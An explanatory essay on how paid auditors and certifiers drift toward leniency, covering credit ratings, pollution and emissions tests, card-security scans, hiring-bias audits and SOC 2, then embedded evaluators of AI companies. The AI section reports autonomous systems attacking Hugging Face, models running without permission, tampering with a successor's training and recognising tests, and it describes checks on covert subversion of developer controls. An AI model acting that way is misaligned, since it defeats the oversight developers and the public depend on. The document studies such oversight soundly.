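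The bank could therefore influence the rating twice. Suppose it adjusts a pool so that the model allows 70 percent AAA instead of 65, although the real risk hasn't changed, and then persuades the agency to allow 80. Griffin and Tang's method would count the last ten points as an adjustment but miss the first five, because those are already in the model's output. Their average of 12.1 points leaves out whatever banks gained by tuning their pools to the software, and the study does not measure how much tuning took place.

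Judgment should protect against this, because an analyst who sees that a bank has built a pool around a weakness in the model can lower the rating. The agencies argued for judgment on similar grounds. They said in their published methods that a CDO's manager, legal documents, insurance and access to emergency cash mattered, and Fitch described its ratings as the work of a committee and "not simply model output". They were right in principle, since an auditor who always accepts the software's answer adds nothing to it.

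The adjustments don't look like an attempt to account for those features, though. Griffin and Tang found that neither the manager's experience nor insurance, spare collateral or emergency credit explained them. More than half of the variation in the adjustments was related to how small an AAA share the model had allowed. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades by July 2009, a finding Griffin and Tang repeated in the published version of 2012. If the analysts had known something reassuring that the model missed, those CDOs should have held up better than the model suggested.

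The agencies denied acting to please clients. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress in October 2008 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that the agency compromised its standards for issuers. Griffin and Tang accept that evidence of misconduct was mostly limited to a few embarrassing emails among the more than two million the commission examined. Their results show a pattern in the ratings but can't show what the analysts were thinking. An analyst could have believed that a typical CDO deserved about 75 percent AAA and treated any lower answer as a quirk of the software.

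The study also can't show that payment caused the adjustments, because issuers paid for all the ratings in it. Duflo and colleagues mention two comparisons that help. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's surveillance team, which monitors existing CDOs, judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Both teams worked for the same agency, so a difference in expertise between agencies can't explain that result.

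### Can clients shop without any dishonest auditor?

A client can get an inflated rating even when every agency is honest. Suppose the right AAA share for a CDO is 70 percent, and each agency's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. A client that asks two agencies and publishes only the higher figure will get about 72.8 percent on average, or about 74.2 percent with three agencies. This practice is called rating shopping. Testing several variants of an AI model and publishing only the best score inflates the result in the same way.

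An agency can also raise its own rating to match a more generous rival, which researchers call catering. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* tried to distinguish catering from shopping in CDO ratings. If issuers were only shopping, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's should have been safer, because two agencies had independently approved it. Tranches with both ratings instead defaulted more often than those with only one, even though investors had paid more for them. The agencies also made upward adjustments when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. The two agencies typically approved AAA tranches of identical size, even when they disagreed considerably about the risks.

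In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) modelled a ratings market with three problems: agencies gain business by understating risk, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. In the model, adding a second agency can make the market less efficient because it gives the issuer somewhere else to go. This resembles the pattern among New York's garages. Bennett and colleagues cite similar evidence from company bonds, where Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings rose and became less informative after a third agency entered the market.

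Reputation works against this pressure. In a simplified version of the theory, leniency pays if:

gain from this client > chance of exposure × future profit lost if exposed

Suppose an agency earns $600,000 from a CDO and would lose $50 million in future profit if investors discovered that it had inflated the rating. Inflating the rating is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 1.2 percent. In a boom, few CDOs fail and fewer investors ask questions, so the chance of exposure falls. Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in booms, when investors are also buying the most debt.

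Some evidence suggests that reputation restrains auditors. Duflo and colleagues report, from a companion study, that Gujarat auditors known for greater accuracy could charge somewhat more even under the old terms, perhaps because some cleaner factories wanted a report that the regulator would believe. In New York, established garages responded to nearby rivals only about a quarter as strongly as garages in their first year of testing. Established garages had more to lose if the state suspended their licences, though newcomers also needed customers more urgently. Auditors of troubled companies were more willing to warn about their larger clients, which also suggests that reputation restrains them.

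However, size and reputation are not enough. The major rating agencies were large, famous and few, yet their CDO ratings failed on a huge scale. By July 2009, only 37 percent of the original AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample were intact. Reputation is a weaker restraint when mistakes take years to show, or when all the major agencies make the same mistake and clients have no better agency to switch to.

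According to a theoretical model by Thanassoulis, an economist at the University of Warwick, markets with many small competitors can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the dishonest act provokes an emotional reaction. New York's garages had neither protection, because they all sold the same test at the same price, and a mechanic who passed a car that should have failed never met the people who breathed its exhaust.

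### Would rerunning the test have helped?

In Gujarat, back-checks were central to the solution. People with no interest in the result repeated the auditors' measurements and exposed the false readings. Free software wouldn't have been enough, because an outsider needs access to the chimney and the waste pipe. Pollution also changes from day to day, so one mismatch proves little. The evidence against the auditors came from comparing hundreds of readings.

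Nearly three quarters of the dust readings in the reports the regulator already had were just below the limit, which could have raised suspicion without any new measurements. The regulator would still have needed some back-checks to rule out innocent explanations, such as factories spending only enough on pollution control to comply, but it could have used the reports alone to decide where to start checking.

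New York's test was already easy to repeat, which was part of the problem. Motorists wanted a pass, and if their car failed they could take it to other garages until it passed. A state inspector retesting a sample of passed cars would have been looking for false passes instead. If a mechanic had erased the fault codes, an immediate retest could have produced the same false pass, so the inspector would have needed to wait until the car had covered around 50 miles, enough for its computer to complete its checks. An immediate retest would have caught garages that connected the testing device to a cleaner car.

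The state conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of test facilities in 2010, at least one for each facility. Together with consumer complaints, these led to 66 revoked licences and 109 suspensions. The study found signs of leniency despite this enforcement, so occasional inspections apparently didn't remove the incentive to be lenient.

CDO investors could have learned a lot from a rerun if they had the data. The agencies offered their cash-flow tools to investors as well as banks, and sold detailed information about existing CDOs. An investor who compared the model's AAA share with the actual one could have seen a 27-point gap and asked why. But few investors had reliable information before the sale, and banks often hadn't finished assembling the pool by then. The agencies also didn't publish the adjustment separately, so an investor would have had to calculate it.

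To judge whether the agency was right to depart from its model, investors needed its reasons at the time of the rating and, later, a record of how adjusted CDOs had performed compared with the others. Even a perfect rerun of the model wouldn't have shown whether the adjustment was right, and it would have repeated any mistake in the model's assumptions, including how likely the loans were to default together.

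## What is a certificate worth when the testing is routine?

An online shop needs a security certificate to keep its bank account for card payments, and a software start-up may need a security report before a large customer will sign. Either business may want only a pass, and the people who rely on the result rarely examine the testing. Certifiers then have reason to compete on price and leniency. But even a lenient test can lead a business to fix some serious faults.

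A certificate is weak evidence that a company is sound if unsound companies can get one almost as easily. Suppose half of all companies are sound, and 95 percent of sound companies and 90 percent of unsound ones pass. A company with a certificate then has a 51 percent chance of being sound, compared with 50 percent for a company picked at random.

### Getting a faulty shop certified

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require every business that handles card data to meet a security standard. Online shops must have a vendor scan their sites from outside every three months. Only merchants with more than a million transactions a year may need an on-site audit, so most shops rely on the scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves. The longest version of the questionnaire has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of them.

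*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) tested the scans on a working online shop built with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of them detectable from outside. The industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before it could pass. The researchers ordered scans from six services, fixed only what each one required, and repeated the scan until the shop got its certificate. For the two most expensive services, they used free trials with the same features as the paid versions.

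| Scanner | Yearly price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Fixes required | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 | 17 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 | 21 | 21 | 7 |
| 3 (not approved) | $804 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 | 17 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| 6 (not approved) | $236 | 16 | 9 | 20 |

The last two columns don't always add up to 29, mainly because fixing one flaw sometimes removed another. Scanners 3 and 6 were not on the approved list of the PCI Security Standards Council, which runs the scheme, but the researchers included them because some shops used such services.

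All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. The shop accepted customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, which should have meant automatic failure, but none of the scanners detected this. They also missed SQL injection flaws in the login pages, which let an attacker send commands to the database by typing them into a form. The scanners had apparently tested for such flaws, since each sent the shop between 24,000 and 147,000 requests.

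Some scanners also passed the shop despite flaws they had detected. All six found that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, and four passed the shop anyway. Rahaman and colleagues conclude that none of the six fully met the scanning rules, although in their detailed results they fault only five for ignoring flaws they had found. Scanner 2 required a fix for everything it found, but it missed some flaws that should have stopped the shop from passing.

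More expensive scans were not reliably stricter. Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's technology and gave the same results for a sixth of the price. Scanner 5 was cheaper still and required three more fixes than either. But the study covered only four of the 97 approved vendors, and the scanners it tested in 2019 may have improved or got worse since.

### What free scanners found

The researchers also tried two free website scanners, w3af and ZAP, on seven flaws that all six services had missed. W3af found the unencrypted login and ZAP found one of the two SQL injection flaws. Two commercial website scanners, from the companies behind Scanners 2 and 5, found none of the seven. The free tools therefore added to what the services found, but the researchers did not test whether they could replace a paid scan.

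Rahaman and colleagues then wrote their own free scanner, which ran 17 of the 29 tests gently enough to use on working shops. Of the 1,203 sites they scanned, all of which took card payments, 1,031 (86 percent) had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The most common violation, found on 760 sites, was loading program code from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had altered it. Even without that test, at least 43 percent of the sites would have failed, because 520 had two or more disqualifying violations.

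The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, since banks require one, but they could not confirm it. Some shops may never have sent their bank an adequate report. Either way, the banks could have found many of the violations themselves with a free tool.

But such a tool would have to be accurate. A restricted version of w3af scanned 100 of the live sites and flagged 27 for unencrypted connections, 17 of them wrongly. The researchers' own scanner gave one false alarm across all its tests on the same sites, but they had designed both the scanner and the comparison.

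### Why leniency can matter more than price

A shop that wants only a certificate has to pay for the repairs as well as the scan:

cost of a pass = price of the scan + number of required fixes × cost per fix

Suppose each fix costs $200. A year's certification then costs $6,390 with Scanner 2, $2,850 with Scanner 5 and $2,495 with Scanner 4. Scanner 5 has a lower price than Scanner 4, but it requires three more fixes, which makes certification more expensive. Scanner 3 leaves the most flaws and is the cheapest way to pass, at $1,404, even though its subscription costs more than three times as much as Scanner 6's.

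A strict scanner can also make a shop pay for unnecessary fixes. Scanner 2 reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to change the shop's code to pass the scan. After an experience like that, a shop owner might well switch to a less strict scanner.

A shop that fears a break-in has a reason to pay for the stricter scan. Scanner 2 costs $3,895 more than Scanner 4 in this example. If a break-in would cost the shop $100,000, the stricter scan is worth the extra money only if it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by at least about four percentage points. The shop's calculation leaves out the losses of its customers and their banks.

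New York's garages could compete for emissions-test customers only on leniency and convenience, because the state fixed the price. Vendors of payment-card security scans can also compete on price. Buyers who want a strict scan have trouble finding one, partly because some vendors' terms forbid customers from publishing test results. Because of such terms, Rahaman and colleagues did not name the six services they tested.

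The PCI Security Standards Council supervises the vendors. It told the researchers that it kept changing its test sites to prevent gaming, and that it routinely warned or removed vendors after feedback from customers. But customers are more likely to complain about a false alarm than about an easy pass. The Council could correct for this by anonymously submitting faulty online shops to the vendors, as the researchers did.

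### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the software for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The main calculation takes one line:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 men and 90 women. The selection rates are 50 and 45 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. For software that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and does not require an employer to stop using biased software.

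Anyone with the applicant counts can calculate the ratio in a spreadsheet. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software from their company, Eticas, that automates the tests. The employer or its software supplier holds the counts, though, so an outsider can check the calculation but not the counts themselves.

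Missing answers can change the result substantially. Suppose another 100 applicants in the example did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 90 out of 300, or 30 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Neither extreme is likely, but a reader who sees only the published 0.90 can't tell how much the missing answers could change it.

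*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 116 audits that employers and software suppliers had published by November 2024. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where the number of missing answers was known, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure was 28 percent if the applicants with missing answers had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

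Auditors disagreed about which groups the rules allowed as the comparison, so they applied the formula differently. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the comparison group is always the most selected one.

The law also lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16 percent of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. An audit like this can produce an acceptable ratio, but it provides no information about the software.

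### What employers published, and what auditors did

Few employers published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. With some help from the employers, they found 18 reports. This does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law, because the law covers only software that plays a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could therefore use the same product, with only one needing an audit.

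The published results looked good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, or 2.3 percent, were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The two findings are compatible because each report Wright and colleagues collected contained about 30 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, about half of reports that size would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

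The good results may also reflect what employers chose to publish. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining can make legal sense, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists about how they worked under the law. One auditor said that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results" from a client's data, though none admitted doing so. Auditors often guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

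The interviewees also disagreed about what independence required. Some refused to advise the companies they audited, while others sold advice alongside the audit. Two said advisory work paid better than audits. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called that independent. The formula had standardised the arithmetic, but auditors still chose the data and needed to keep their clients.

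### When the regulator checks the paperwork

New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces the city's AI hiring law mainly by waiting for complaints. The State Comptroller examined the department's work up to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

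The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They didn't need access to the software, so publishing the audits made a second check possible, but more than two years passed before anyone in government made that check and reported on it. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

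### Buying the software and the auditor together

Many business customers won't buy software from a company until it shows them a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how the company protects data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes how purchasing teams demand the report and move on once they have it. Buyers who never read past the opinion give the supplier no reason to pay for a thorough audit.

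Dozens of firms now sell software that prepares companies for the audit. Some promise results in weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*. Some also refer clients to an auditor, who then depends on the software firm for business. The client still pays for its own audit, but the software firm can send hundreds of clients elsewhere if an auditor is slow or difficult.

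Others sell both the software and the audit. Thoropass sells compliance software and has its own audit firm, which it assigns to a client on the first day, according to YesPress' *Thoropass*. This can save time, because the auditor can reject weak evidence early. But the business may also lose a software customer if its auditor is critical. Thoropass has criticised low-cost auditors and "SOC-in-a-box" software for reducing the audit to a checkbox exercise, and its audit firm has passed the profession's peer review.

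### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sold compliance software, of arranging fake audits. In *Delve*, the group alleged that the company gave customers invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and wrote conclusions that auditors then approved without proper checks. The group also said that nearly all of Delve's clients had used the same two audit firms, and that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were almost identical.

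Delve denied this and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Its chief executive called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated". On 28 March a Delve employee gave internal screenshots and videos to DeepDelver, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*, which presented the leak as seriously damaging to Delve's denial.

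The similarity of the reports is the easiest claim to check, but it is weak evidence of fraud by itself. Small software companies often use the same cloud services and written policies, so a template would repeat the same sentences for all of them. Templates would not explain the more serious allegations, which are that records describe board meetings that never happened and that someone wrote an auditor's conclusion before the auditor had tested anything. These allegations rest on DeepDelver's account and leaked material, and Delve disputes them. Several customers said they were leaving Delve, but they may only have been protecting their reputations.

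Delve's prices were low whether or not the allegations are true. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, puts them at $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that could include SOC 2 and two other certifications. If half of a $6,000 fee went to auditors at $200 an hour, that would buy 15 hours of work across all three certifications. An honest auditor could do little in that time beyond confirming what the software had collected.

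Customers may bear much of the harm if a report turns out to be false. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could face legal liability. That gives customers a reason to ask about the auditor, but only if they expect someone to discover that the report is false.

### What the accountants' institute advises

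The AICPA treats ties with software firms as a threat that auditors must assess and, where necessary, reduce. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* gives two main examples. The software firm may pressure the auditor to give up their own judgment, or the fee arrangement may give the auditor a financial interest in pleasing the firm. An auditor who adopts safeguards under the AICPA's independence framework must document them.

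Some warning signs are visible before the audit starts. People may question an auditor's independence if it accepts an unrealistic deadline, or if the software firm promises clients a favourable result. Under the AICPA's code, an accountant who endorses false claims that someone else makes on their behalf can be liable for them.

Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, said some firms were "leaning too heavily" on the software without applying the judgment that the standards require. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes him and describes new guidance for the accountants who inspect each other's work. One concern is that firms do not design each audit around the client's risks. The AICPA also planned to increase its oversight of these inspections from June 2026, according to the compliance firm CertPro.

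Unlike a customer, a peer reviewer can see the auditor's working papers and check whether the auditor tested anything that the software had not already marked as satisfactory. But an auditor that copies the software's evidence into its files may look thorough, so the reviewer would also need to check some of that evidence against the client's systems.

### Can a weak certificate still raise standards?

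Every card scanner in the 2019 study required the shop to make repairs. The most lenient required three, and the approved ones required between 10 and 21. The scans may also have made a difference on live sites, since flaws absent from all six certified shops were rare or absent there too.

| Flaw | Certified shops without it, of 6 | Live sites with it, of 1,203 |
|---|---|---|
| Default database password | 6 | 0% |
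| Visitors can browse the server's folders | 6 | 0% |
| A risky diagnostic command left on | 6 | 4% |
| Database reachable from the internet | 2 | 5% |
| Server reveals details useful to attackers | 1 | 21% |
| No check on program code from elsewhere | 1 | 63% |
| Sensitive information sent unencrypted | 0 | 14% |

This comparison is rough. Software makers may have removed some of these flaws by changing their default settings, and a shop with no database password might not survive long enough for researchers to find it. A better test would compare similar shops with and without compulsory scans. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if shops fixed only what the scans required. If so, making one more test compulsory, and checking that vendors enforce it, could improve thousands of sites without more expert judgment.

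SOC 2 software may also have improved ordinary practice. Auditors used to accept dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, but the software can collect records directly from a client's systems. These records are harder to fake than screenshots, and they free the auditor to examine other things, provided the fee covers the time.

In New York, the law made some employers examine their software for the first time. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients had been reluctant to share data but gave full access after the first results showed a problem. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers stopped using the software, even without enforcement. Whether applicants are better off is unclear, because the law does not require employers to measure the bias of the people who now do the screening.

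## Who pays AI evaluators, and what may they publish?

Some of the outside groups that examine the most advanced AI models don't charge the developer a fee, so they have less reason to flatter it than a paid evaluator would. But the developer decides how much they can see and can remove confidential evidence from their reports. Groups that want access again also have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

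### Why work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to non-public systems. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed using embedded evaluators to check that a slowdown was real. According to Krywko, Amodei offered them access comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have and the right to publish their findings.

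OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Altman promised "employee-like access" after details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed later that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is weaker than Altman's pledge because a company could keep it without letting outsiders see what its employees see. OpenAI presents its later pilot as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when presenting the pilot, and worried that the company was retreating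 from that pledge.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for evaluators working inside AI companies. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months, and a badly behaved model could already have started running without permission or tampered with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

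Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it gains if companies accept this argument. But the point about procedures is hard to rebut, because a harness tests only the model, however many questions it sends, and can't show whether anyone at the company reads the alarms.

Critics worry that auditors who work alongside the people they are judging will grow too close to them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends.

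But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. His two points conflict, since an auditor who spends months talking with engineers will probably come to like some of them. Neither critic offered data on AI evaluators. However, one rating agency's separate surveillance team had a better record, which suggests that some distance helps.

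### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

According to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

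Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison describes the daily work better than the balance of power, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator's examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong, and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

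### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI introduced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose jobs and terms differ. Reinforcement learning, in the METR row, means training a model by rewarding the results its developer wants.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
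| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; computing power | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Access to model internals | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run; training, test and monitoring records | Sets its own priorities within the run |
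| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests and transcripts; computing power | Six weeks from early December |

Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI will pay for the computing power and supply devices, infrastructure and desks. METR has said that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

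It is less clear whether Apollo or Goodfire receives a fee. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. A company can reasonably pay a contractor to help its engineers find faults, but that work isn't an independent audit.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce evaluator before the work begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Most employers would run similar checks on visitors to a sensitive workplace, but OpenAI could also exclude a known critic by interpreting one of those grounds too broadly. Transluce has promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, but has not promised to name any evaluators OpenAI rejects.

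### What can the public learn?

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

If Transluce found ten problems and four concerned an internal-only model, the public would learn of at most six. The other four would still reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the full report. Transluce describes this committee as independent and can also take disputes to it. The committee may well act on the findings, but if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, the restriction keeps from the public the results that outside testers were previously least able to get.

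Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish a claim based only on a conversation. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a safety monitor was off for a week in August, Apollo can look for records that prove it or ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement, called an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but it also lets the company keep a true story out of the report when Apollo can't access the records.

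OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Amodei accepted the same limit in his September proposal. Edwards was still wary, and told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thought a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. This goes too far, because nobody needs customers' private data to judge whether a model is safe. Edwards's objection is harder to answer, because almost any detailed evidence about how a company trains its models could help a competitor. A company can therefore often find an honest commercial reason to remove the evidence that embarrasses it.

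The main protection for readers is the evaluator's right to describe the limits on its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce can likewise disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Such disclosures let readers see which conclusions have visible evidence and which rest on trust, but readers still can't check the ones that rest on trust.

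### The dispute over Apollo's access

Critics called OpenAI's programme too narrow as soon as it appeared. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint might hesitate to get in touch.

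OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce accepts that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo also complained in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo had set out to test.

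Apollo plans to examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The company would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Access to one part of one model's training could support only a piece of the first claim. Suppose training has five parts, a problem is equally likely to arise in any of them, and Apollo would find 90 percent of the problems in any part it examined. With access to one part, Apollo would have an 18 percent chance of finding the problem. If Apollo had initially put the chance of a problem at 50 percent, a clean result would lower that estimate only to 45 percent with access to one part, but to 9 percent with access to all five.

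Chen's word "initial" leaves room for wider access later, and talks were continuing on 5 December. But that doesn't fully settle the argument, because OpenAI's November list of models, data and monitoring records was also for the first stage of Apollo's work. If Meinke described the access correctly, it was narrower than that list.

Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In September it had also warned, in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

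### How can an evaluator depend on a company that pays it nothing?

Access to an AI company's models rewards an evaluator even when no money changes hands. An outside evaluator with access to a leading company can study models that no other outsider has seen, which helps it recruit researchers, attract donations and publish work that people read. Suppose an evaluator values a year of access at $2 million and believes that a harsh report would raise its chance of losing that access from 10 to 40 percent. Publishing the report would then reduce the expected value of its access by $600,000.

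The timing can add to this pressure. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. The six weeks end in January, so Transluce may be writing about OpenAI while negotiating with it.

Free computing power creates a similar tie, because a non-profit that gets it from the developer would have to raise more money or run fewer tests if the relationship ended.

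Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company, and a whole organisation can similarly gain from being bought by it. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, though a buyer can make another offer.

A former employee who still owns $2 million of a company's stock would lose $100,000 if a critical report lowered the price by 5 percent. An evaluator can require its staff to sell such shares, but personal ties are harder to remove. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

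AI companies and safety officials defend these links by saying that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to evaluating models. The argument is serious, because someone who has trained a model knows where to look for problems. In the formula for audit quality, a ban on former employees might improve reporting but weaken detection. Barring evaluators from assessing their old employer for a few years would weaken detection less, since they could still evaluate other companies.

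Nobody has measured how much these ties change AI evaluators' reports, although the Gujarat researchers did so for pollution auditors. Apollo complained about OpenAI within three weeks of announcing the pilot, so dependence on access doesn't always keep evaluators quiet. Chen objected to what he called an attempt to influence decisions while discussions were under way. Readers don't see the complaints that evaluators drop to keep a negotiation going.

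### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set common rules through its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. An evaluator can use the standard's checklist to publish the conditions of a particular evaluation, and Transluce will do so for the OpenAI pilot.

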